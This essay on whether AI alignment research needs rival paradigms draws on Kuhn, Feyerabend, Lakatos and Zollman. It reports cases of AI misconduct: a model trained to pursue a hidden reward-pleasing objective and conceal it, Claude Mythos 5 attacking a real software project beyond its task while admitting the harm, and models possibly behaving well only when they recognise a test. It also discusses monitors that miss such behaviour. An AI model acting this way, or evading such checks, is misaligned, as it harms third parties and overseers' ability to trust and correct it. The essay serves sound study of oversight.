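In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on similar dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits, so anyone who saw only the test would have thought the training had worked.

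The test and the audits both came from one company, so a different set of cases exposed this error, not a rival approach. When one group finds a mistake that another missed, the discovery supports pluralism if the group that found it succeeded because it worked differently. If a second look with the same methods would have been enough, a laboratory could get the same benefit by hiring more people.

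### A search for a planted objective

In the best-controlled case, the researchers hid the error themselves. RLHF usually relies on a reward model, a program trained on past human ratings to predict what raters prefer. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, invented a list of errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. They trained a language model on documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit errors on the list that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it seemed to have learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. The researchers then trained it not to admit this.

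Four teams then audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. The successful teams used several methods, including unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that split a model's internal activity into simpler features.

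Studying behaviour alone was therefore not enough for the one team that had to rely on it. But the experiment can't show that looking inside the model made the difference, because the other teams received both the weights and the training data, and searching the data for suspicious documents requires no theory of what happens inside a network. Access may have mattered more than approach, which would weaken the idea that a second organisation is automatically a good check, since outside groups can often study only a model's behaviour.

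### Companies testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested the alignment of each other's public models, all of which are now old. Each company used its own tests, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic published its results that August in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and OpenAI published a separate report.

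Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as the Claude models overall. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a hallucination test. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. The Claude models were also somewhat easier to jailbreak than o3.

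This is weak evidence about blind spots, because the reports don't establish that either developer was unaware of the faults the other found. Both companies also tested behaviour by putting models in difficult situations and grading their responses. They differed mainly in which situations they thought of. Having a second organisation helped in that respect, but both would have missed any fault that no behavioural test could reveal.

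### Two investigations of one incident

In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. The project's maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI and Anthropic each investigated and published their results on the same day in October.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), working for AISI, replayed the situation in a simulation. They let the model continue its task and separately asked it about the maintainer. Mythos 5 often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, it said that doing so would harm a real person. Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, showed some gap between their answers and their actions, although its size depended on the wording of the question. An evaluator who only asked questions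 would have got reassuring answers from models that then continued the attack.

AISI also questioned an apparent improvement in alignment. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to carry out an attack in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in only 0.3%. But newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 considered in 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognising a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagreed about which explanation was right.

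In nine of the original test's 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond its task and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine, while AISI's investigation concentrated on the worst one. AISI also compared Anthropic's models with OpenAI's. It had full access to the models' written reasoning, but not to the details of how their developers had trained them, so it left the ultimate cause open.

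The two investigations were not entirely independent. AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the full report says that the two groups worked closely together and discussed their findings. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two teams who had never spoken. Their disagreement about the newer models is more informative because it persisted despite their discussions.

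Anthropic had already found a blind spot in its monitoring while analysing an earlier incident. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour. The model had wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, and the monitor would have treated that as a valid justification. A monitor that relies on a model's account of its actions can repeat the model's mistakes.

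In another case, Anthropic found its own omission while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator, before METR had contributed any method or analysis of its own. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for occasions when Claude reached the open internet during security tests and broke into real systems, and had found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling the files noticed some transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

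### How researchers changed their minds about neurons

Interpretability researchers have been revising a much more basic assumption. A neuron in an artificial network combines numbers from other parts of the network and passes on a single number, its activation. Early researchers hoped to understand networks one neuron at a time, with one neuron detecting curves, for example, and another detecting dogs. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described neurons that didn't work this way, including one in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

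Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons wherever they won't interfere. If that is right, which concepts share a neuron is nearly arbitrary, and studying neurons individually is hopeless. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In the small language model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for how understandable it was. Much of the field therefore switched from studying neurons directly to studying the features found by sparse autoencoders.

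In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as those features, so tracing how a model produces an answer need not involve more neurons than features.

In October, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the original evidence for superposition had been misread. Cammarata and Olah had found the first example in 2019. InceptionV1 seemed to spread its detection of cars across several neurons for dogs, as if storing the information for later neurons to recover. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that no later neuron recovers it, and knows of no second published example. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last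 layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars is detecting a V shape found in images of both.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if you count positive and negative activations separately. The number depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these patterns were unrelated, but its development during training shows how one grew out of another.

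Two teams followed with more systematic tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a newer Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also gave a judge model short descriptions of neurons, and it could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons are mixed.

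Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron fires on two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, about password cracking and about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. The standard automated description of this neuron, based on what activates it, doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less.

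The John neuron is a good example of a blind spot. Collecting more text that made the neuron fire would have given a researcher more reason to call it mixed. Looking at its output was a different method, although both methods are part of interpretability.

### Did insiders or outsiders correct the error?

Both insiders and outsiders helped challenge the older view. Cammarata helped create it at OpenAI, then challenged it from another company. Anthropic promoted it in 2023, and its researchers published evidence against it three years later. Outsiders had also continued to work on the alternative. Tigges and colleagues cite researchers who kept studying neurons from 2021 onwards, and inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, credits the research laboratory Transluce with foundational work in November 2025. An earlier forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*,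 described three ways that a neuron could look mixed without superposition.

This supports a mild form of pluralism. The alternative explanation was available for anyone to test, and some researchers had kept developing methods for testing it. But a separate approach may not have been necessary, because Cammarata made the correction partly by returning to the same network with better tools. Newer networks also seem easier to interpret than older ones, so researchers in 2020 or 2023 may have been right about some of the networks they had.

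The revision is also still disputed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. Hilton's point could hold even if most neurons have a single function, since knowing what each one does doesn't explain what millions of them do together.

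Outsiders tested part of the new evidence within three weeks. inneratom-ai noticed that all of Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model, and repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing each model's prediction error to rise by the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A model that needs only a small share of its neurons can therefore still be very hard to understand.

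An older image network, AlexNet (2012), provides some contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations of AlexNet were more complete and easier to understand when they used combinations of neurons rather than single neurons. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's older design.

Part of the disagreement may be about words. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that a neuron can pass one of the tests researchers use for whether it has a single meaning and fail another. The John neuron fails if it has to fire on similar inputs, but passes if it only has to play one role in the model's computation. Two teams could therefore report opposite results about the same neuron without either making a mistake.

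### Looking inside a model that passed its test

Studying a model's neurons has already helped expose a problem that ordinary behavioural tests can miss. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as facts useful for cyberattacks. They usually check the result by asking the model questions about the subject, and if it answers badly, the knowledge appears to be gone.

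Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons before and after unlearning. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Reis and La Cava's torch is meant to find this kind of failure, which a test of the model's answers misses because the training has changed those answers.

A more demanding behavioural test can also reveal that knowledge has survived unlearning, although looking inside the models helped to explain how it survived. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, and the models recovered many others that were not in the retraining data.

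Methods that don't depend on a model's words may soon matter more. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In response, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain whole networks towards more immediate safety work, including monitors that read a model's internal activity.

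### How often does anyone check?

Famous corrections are weak evidence of how much routine checking goes on. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a first attempt to measure it, a pilot study of ten alignment papers: four on RLHF, three on safety testing, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously.

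Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common. However, the sample has only ten papers, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share of verified papers runs up to 27.8%, and Navaie alone classified all ten. The measure also tends to undercount verification, because a paper can hardly cite a replication done after its publication. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second person classifying them, is under way.

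### Errors that nobody caught

We only know about errors that someone eventually noticed, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all errors a second approach would find. Published results are also biased, because researchers are more eager to report that a new method found something than that it found nothing.

Capture–recapture, a standard method ecologists use to count animals, can also estimate how many flaws two searches have both missed. Suppose one auditor finds 20 flaws in a system, a second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second auditor found half of the flaws the first one found. If the two searches were independent, the second auditor probably found about half of all the flaws, which makes about 30 in total. Together they have found 25, so about 5 remain.

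This calculation fails when the auditors share a blind spot. If the system has another 30 flaws that neither auditor could ever see, the counts of 20, 15 and 10 stay the same, so the estimate is still 5 remaining flaws when the true number is 35. Even without a complete blind spot, flaws that are easy for both auditors to find make the estimate too low because they increase the overlap.

Planting flaws avoids part of the problem, because the researchers know what the auditors should have found. Marks and colleagues could tell that their fourth team had missed something, which they could not have known if the team had audited an ordinary model. But people can only plant flaws they have thought of, and auditors trained in the same approach are likely to think of similar ones. A project could make the test harder by asking researchers from a rival approach to choose which flaws to plant.

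## Should scientists agree on one paradigm or keep rivals alive?

Researchers who share an approach tend to miss the same flaws, but they also save a lot of time, because they don't have to argue about fundamentals before starting work. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1960s about whether this is a good trade. Thomas Kuhn defended agreement on a single paradigm, while Paul Feyerabend thought scientists should develop rival theories even when the accepted one seems to be doing well. Both believed that evidence alone rarely overthrows a major theory and that scientists need an alternative before they can reject one, but they disagreed about when to start working on that alternative.

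### Why Kuhn wanted scientists to agree

In 1959 Kuhn gave a lecture called "The Essential Tension" at a conference on how to identify creative scientific talent. He argued that a good scientist needs both divergent thinking, the ability to strike out in new directions, and convergent thinking, the ability to work patiently within a tradition. Many people associated creativity with divergent thinking, but Kuhn thought convergent thinking mattered just as much. One of his examples was the study of light. Before Newton, several schools had different ideas of what light was, and each new author had to rebuild the subject from scratch. Kuhn considered these authors scientists but thought their work didn't add up to much science.

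Once a field has a paradigm, most of its members do what Kuhn called normal science. They take the theory for granted, use it to solve puzzles, and share a standard for what counts as a solution. If someone fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory.

Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that commitment to a paradigm helps scientists discover where it is wrong: "Anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm." A scientist who has no precise expectations can't be surprised. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was doing a routine study of cathode rays when a coated screen some distance from the shielded apparatus began to glow. He understood the apparatus well enough to know that this shouldn't happen, and seven weeks of further experiments led to the discovery of X-rays. Precise expectations were not enough by themselves,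 though, since at least one other investigator had seen the same glow and discovered nothing.

Kuhn later added an argument about risk when he replied to critics in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). Scientists in one field share values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, but they apply them differently, depending on their personality, education and earlier research. Critics thought this made Kuhn's account of scientific choice too vague, but Kuhn thought it protected science, because if everyone had the same threshold for giving up on a theory, the whole field would make the same mistake at the same time. Most claims that a theory has broken down are wrong, so some scientists need to stay with the theory and show how it can explain the awkward result. A few are right, so others need to take the risk of looking for an alternative.

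Kuhn mentioned that a profession could also spread the risk by calculating each theory's chances and assigning a corresponding share of its scientists to it. He meant this as an absurdity, but a research funder has to do something similar.

### How a community can explain an anomaly away

Kuhn's own examples include some of the best evidence against his view. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier each collected a gas we now call oxygen, and both checked it with a standard test for the "goodness" of air. They mixed two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what was left. They had learned from experience that ordinary air left one volume and any other gas left more. Oxygen left about one volume, so both took it for a form of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost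 nothing was left.

Oxygen would have passed as air in Priestley's test, however carefully he repeated it in the usual proportions. Kuhn pointed out that anyone who relied on the test was also assuming that no gas could behave as oxygen does.

Scientists can also get the right result and refuse to believe it. When physicists and chemists bombarded uranium with neutrons in the 1930s, they expected to produce other heavy elements and chose chemical tests to find them. In fact, uranium atoms were splitting into much lighter ones. After almost five years of such work, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported in 1939 that, as chemists, they ought to call one of the products barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. But they added that, as "nuclear chemists", they couldn't yet accept a result that contradicted all previous experience.

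Kuhn also described a psychological experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman in which people briefly saw playing cards, including a few impossible ones such as a black four of hearts. People usually mistook the impossible cards for ordinary ones without hesitation. Even when they had forty times as long as they needed to recognise a normal card, they misidentified more than 10% of the impossible ones.

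Kuhn accepted that a paradigm greatly restricts what scientists see. But he argued that their resistance to change is useful because it stops them from dropping a good theory at every odd result, so any anomaly that survives long enough to cause a crisis is likely to be important. This argument assumes that scientists have time to recognise their errors. Chemists could mistake oxygen for air for a few years without doing any damage, but a project that deployed a misaligned system might not be able to correct its mistake.

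Feyerabend objected instead, in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, that everything Kuhn said about normal science was also true of safe-breaking. A safe-breaker accepts the current theory of safes and solves one puzzle after another, and colleagues blame the safe-breaker for any failure. But a safe-breaker's aim is money, whereas Kuhn had not said what scientists aim for, so success at solving puzzles couldn't show that they were getting closer to it. Kuhn replied that it did no harm if the description also fitted bank robbers. That answer is reasonable for a historian describing science, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a field is making progress. An alignment team, for example, could become very good at raising benchmark scores without making any system safer.

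### Feyerabend's case for rivals

Feyerabend agreed with Kuhn that scientists should often keep a theory despite evidence against it, because the theory may improve and the experiments may be wrong. He called this the principle of tenacity. For example, it took about 25 years to explain why D. C. Miller's repetition of a famous experiment on the speed of light had seemed to contradict Einstein's theory of relativity. But if scientists may always keep a theory when the facts are against it, facts alone can never remove it. That takes a rival theory that explains what the old one couldn't. Feyerabend therefore added a principle of proliferation, under which scientists should invent and develop alternatives all the time, not only in a crisis.

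A theory without rivals also becomes harder to criticise as it ages. Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), described how this happens. Scientists settle on fixed ways of measuring things and interpreting the results, and their vocabulary becomes tied to the theory. They patch the theory when it disagrees with an experiment, and set aside any results they can't make it fit. Eventually the theory fits any possible result, so it no longer predicts anything.

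Feyerabend's most important argument was that some evidence against a theory can't be found without a rival theory. His main example was Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, which scientists had known about since the early nineteenth century. The classical second law of thermodynamics implies that no machine can keep working just by drawing heat from surroundings that are all at one temperature. A speck in a drop of water seems to do that, because it never stops moving even though pushing through the water takes energy and the only source of energy is the water's heat.

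To prove this directly, physicists would have had to do two things:

1. Follow the speck's exact path, to calculate its changing energy of motion and the work it did against the water.
2. Measure the heat leaving the water around it precisely enough to show that the two amounts matched.

Neither measurement was possible. Feyerabend claimed in *Against Method* that the laws of nature rule out both, so better instruments would not have helped. Physicists who knew only the classical theory could therefore have watched the speck forever without showing that it broke the law.

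The kinetic theory of heat, which says that heat is the motion of molecules, provided a way round this. In 1905 Albert Einstein used it to calculate how far a speck should drift. In one direction, over a time t:

average squared distance = RTt / (3πηrN)

Here R is the gas constant, T the temperature, η the liquid's viscosity, r the speck's radius and N the number of molecules in a mole (a standard amount of a substance). A speck one thousandth of a millimetre across, in water at room temperature, should typically drift about 0.9 thousandths of a millimetre in one second. In four seconds it should drift only twice as far, because the distance grows with the square root of the time. Anyone with a microscope and a clock could check this without measuring heat.

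In *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, Sirtes and Oberheim quote Einstein as writing in 1905 that if specks moved as the kinetic theory predicted, classical thermodynamics could not be exactly true even for objects visible under a microscope, and that if they didn't, this would count heavily against the theory. Jean Perrin's experiments of 1908 to 1911 confirmed the prediction. Physicists kept the second law for large systems, where such fluctuations rarely matter, but gave up the idea that it holds without exception.

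### Did physicists really need the rival?

The philosopher Ronald Laymon argued that scientists didn't need an alternative theory to justify a description of Brownian motion that contradicted the second law of thermodynamics. In his view, a successful rival only made them more confident in that description. *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion* (1988) defends Feyerabend against Laymon. It argues that nobody had refuted the second law before the kinetic theory's predictions were confirmed, and that nobody could have done so without confirming the remarkable predictions of some rival theory.

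Much depends on how to interpret the earlier experiments of Louis Georges Gouy, who varied the conditions to see what affected the motion. According to Sirtes and Oberheim, Gouy's results persuaded some scientists that the second law faced a serious problem, but only those who already believed in atoms. Their opponents, the energeticists, thought matter was continuous and energy was more basic, and they were not persuaded until Perrin's experiments. So there was evidence against the law before 1905, but only people with a rival theory took it seriously. This supports a weaker claim than Feyerabend's, that a rival can help scientists recognise and strengthen evidence they already have, which is nearly all that pluralists need.

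The example has other limits. Sirtes and Oberheim argue that even one such case proves Kuhn wrong about where anomalies come from. That may be true, but one case can't show how often scientists need a rival theory, which a funder would want to know. The kinetic theory was also already well developed, since James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann had worked on its mathematics for decades before Einstein used it. With only a vague suspicion that heat was a kind of motion, physicists in 1905 could not have calculated how far a speck should drift.

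Feyerabend gave no rule for when to stop supporting a rival. In Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, he argued that science benefits when people follow their own inclinations, however strange their ideas. This supports freedom of thought but doesn't help someone with a limited budget. The principle of tenacity makes the difficulty worse, because supporters of any failing approach can say that it only needs more time.

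### Two attempts to have it both ways

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, wanted to let scientists defend a theory without letting them explain everything away. He judged whole research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they can change when something goes wrong. It is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the changes only fix what went wrong.

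Astronomers have had both success and failure in keeping an established theory when observations seemed to contradict it. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it. The two proposals looked equally reasonable at the time.

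Lakatos and Musgrave's volume contains this objection in two forms. Kuhn complained that Lakatos had given no criteria for telling, at the time, whether a programme was degenerating or progressing. Feyerabend argued that the standard means nothing without a time limit, and that any limit would be arbitrary, because a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. One of Lakatos's examples supports Feyerabend. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute this for most of a century, until chemists discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37.

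Lakatos later argued that a scientist may rationally stick with a degenerating programme, as long as the scientist admits how badly it is doing, but that journals may refuse to publish the work and foundations may refuse to fund it. This lets individuals take risks without obliging anyone to support them indefinitely, but it leaves open when a foundation should stop funding a programme.

Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science at Cambridge, argues in *Is Water H2O?* (2012) that a field should cultivate several systems of practice, each with its own methods and aims, rather than assume that one has to win. Simply tolerating them gives the field a fallback if its favourite fails, and one system may serve aims that another neglects. Other benefits come only if their practitioners interact, as when Lavoisier adopted Priestley's experiments and reinterpreted them.

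Chang's main example is phlogiston, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. Most chemists abandoned it in favour of Lavoisier's theory. Chang thinks they did so too early, because phlogiston explained some things that Lavoisier's theory didn't, such as why metals resemble one another, and might have led chemists sooner to ideas about chemical energy. Nobody can test what would have happened, but the example suggests that funders would do better to ask what each approach can do that the others can't than to ask which one is true. For example, the researchers who kept studying individual neurons when most of the field had stopped had methods ready when opinion changed. But Chang's view doesn't tell a funder how much it is worth to keep such alternatives alive.

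### Does alignment research have a paradigm?

Several alignment researchers say the field does not yet have a paradigm. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, says that the field has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, although people broadly agree on which problems need one. AE Studio, a software consultancy that moved into alignment research, called the field "still-probably-preparadigmatic" and concluded that it should try many neglected approaches. It argued that the dominant research agendas may have settled on ideas that are better than similar ones but much worse than something nobody has tried.

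Kuhn gave four conditions for a mature science in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, and alignment research meets only some of them.

| Kuhn's condition | Alignment research |
|---|---|
| The field makes concrete predictions about some range of phenomena | Met: a team can predict that a training method will reduce a certain kind of misbehaviour, then measure it |
| Some interesting class of these predictions succeeds consistently | Doubtful: training Claude on dilemmas like those in a test improved its score on the test but not in separate audits |
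| A theory justifies the methods, explains their limits and suggests how to improve them | Not met: there is no accepted theory of how training will generalise to new situations |
| Improving the predictions is hard enough to demand great talent | Met |

By this standard, alignment is what Kuhn called a proto-science, like chemistry before the middle of the eighteenth century or the study of heredity before the middle of the nineteenth. Although Kuhn is known for defending consensus, he thought that constant criticism and new alternatives were the best strategy for a field without a mature theory to guide research. Feyerabend had met social scientists who wanted to make their subject scientific by restricting criticism and reducing the number of theories to one. Kuhn said that they had badly misunderstood him, and that no recipe could turn a proto-science into a mature science.

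So Kuhn's argument doesn't support making alignment researchers agree now, but it does point to a drawback of disagreement. If every group starts again from its own foundations, as students of light did before Newton, they may never build on one another's results. *Disagreements about Alignment*, a forum post, doubts that the field's basic disagreements will go away on their own. It proposes that researchers work on them deliberately by stating the assumptions behind each framework and looking for weaknesses in them. This is compatible with Kuhn's advice, since people can understand one another's assumptions without sharing them.

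Calling the field "pre-paradigmatic" can also make it sound more varied than it is. Hundreds of people do iterative alignment, and they share routine puzzles and ways of measuring success, as in a mature science. But they lack a theory precise enough for them to know which results should surprise them. Such a field could have the disadvantages of consensus without the main benefit Kuhn claimed for it. Röntgen noticed the glow because it clearly shouldn't have been there. If a model scores slightly worse than expected on a safety test, its developers may be unable to tell whether they have reached the limits of their understanding or just need to adjust the training.

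Alignment's puzzles are also less reliable than those of physics. A puzzle is useful only if people can tell when they have solved it, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. A benchmark designed before models could do this assumes that no model can. Priestley's test for air had the same weakness, because it assumed that a certain kind of gas didn't exist.

Some parts of the field may be more mature than others. Detailed work within one framework may be a good way to find prompts that make a model break its rules, because success is easy to demonstrate. The case for keeping rival frameworks is much stronger in the search for a model's concealed aims, because success there is harder to demonstrate.

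### What a rival approach has to provide

Feyerabend's argument also sets conditions that alignment research may not meet. A rival must address the same phenomena as the accepted theory and predict something different. Researchers can't use two approaches to test each other if they address unrelated questions, however different the approaches are. AE Studio suggested, among other things, reverse-engineering the brain mechanisms behind human empathy. This could become a rival to current training methods, but only after someone has developed it enough to predict which models will behave badly and when.

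The dispute about whether Claude Mythos 5.1 was better aligned than its predecessor, or only better at recognising a test, is closer to what Feyerabend had in mind. Both explanations fit its lower rate of attacks, but they predict different results from an experiment that stopped the model from suspecting a test without changing anything else. If the attacks returned, the improvement was mostly an illusion. Someone who considered only the first explanation would have no reason to run the experiment.

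Lakatos's standard can help judge developers' repairs after a failure. Suppose a model fails a test and its developers train it on similar cases until it passes. The repair is progressive if the model also does better on different tests it wasn't trained for, and degenerating if only the original score improves, as happened with the fictional dilemmas. By the same standard, people who worried early about deception deserve some credit. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warned in 2014 that an AI system might behave well while people were testing it and stop once it was powerful enough. This worry led people to expect that models would recognise tests, and models now often can, although a model can recognise a test without plotting to deceive the testers.

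None of these philosophers had to work to a deadline. Prout's idea was vindicated only after about a century, and the kinetic theory took decades of work to produce a decisive test. If alignment researchers have only a few years before much more capable systems arrive, a rival that is only a rough idea today may not be ready in time. To get Feyerabend's kind of test, a project therefore has to choose some rivals early and fund their development before they have produced any results.

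Kuhn's way of spreading risk also requires that scientists be able to act on their disagreements. *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024) points out that Kuhn's argument assumed that scientists worked as individuals within isolated disciplines. A physicist who lost faith in a theory could often start working on another. Alignment researchers at a large AI company may disagree with one another as much as Kuhn's scientists did, but they need the company's models and computing power to act on their doubts. If one manager decides which experiments to run, the researchers' differences of opinion don't spread the risk.

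## How do research communities settle on one approach too early?

Researchers who choose their methods freely, share their results honestly, and reason well can still all settle on the same approach and abandon the best one because its early results happened to be poor. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) shows how this happens, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

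### How a group can lose the better method

Researchers in the model choose between two methods. They know how well the old one works, but the new one could be slightly better or slightly worse. Each round has three steps:

1. Each researcher uses the method that seems better to them.
2. They look at their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to.
3. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to update how likely it is that the new method is better.

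Researchers who use the old method learn nothing about the new one. If everyone prefers the old method at the same time, nobody produces more evidence about the new method, and the community never goes back to it, even if it is better. Adopting an inferior new method is a mistake that corrects itself, because the people using it keep getting evidence against it.

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers. A, B, C and D think the probability that a new treatment is better is 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only C and D try it. The treatment is better, but C and D each get a discouraging result. Such a result has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each one multiplies the odds in favour of the treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The two results lower D's odds from 0.66/0.34, or 1.94, to 0.86, which is a probability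 of 0.463, so D gives up on the treatment. The others were less confident to begin with, so they give up on it too. The chance that both results are discouraging is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

Now suppose the same four people sit in a circle in the order A, C, B, D. Each person hears only from their two neighbors, so C and D don't hear about each other's results.

| Researcher | At the start | After the results, if everyone shares with everyone | After the results, in the circle |
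|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.316 | 0.410 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.463 | 0.564 |

In the circle, D has seen only one discouraging result and tries the treatment again. The next result has a 60% chance of being encouraging, which would bring D back to 0.66. After three encouraging results in a row, B would switch to the new treatment too.

Such a group needs what Zollman later called "transient diversity", a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for people to recognise the better one, then gives way to agreement.

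### Did this happen with stomach ulcers?

Zollman's historical example is research on the cause of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the 1870s, some doctors blamed bacteria and others acid. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination. In Zollman's account, most researchers then dropped the bacterial hypothesis. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and was eventually fined. Robin Warren saw the bacteria again in 1979. He and Barry Marshall later showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers, and they won a Nobel Prize for this in 2005.

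*Rethinking the History of Peptic Ulcer Disease and Its Relevance for Network Epistemology* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) questions Palmer's role. It analyses the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and finds that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. If this is right, doctors did neglect the better theory for decades, but not because the results of one discouraging study spread too widely.

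Palmer's mistake also came from a blind spot, rather than the kind of bad luck in Zollman's model. Palmer used a Gram stain, which shows *H. pylori* poorly. A silver stain shows it well, but doctors used that mainly for nerve tissue. Another thousand biopsies with the Gram stain would probably have given the same answer. The researchers in the model have no blind spots, so more data would always help them.

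### When does it help to share less?

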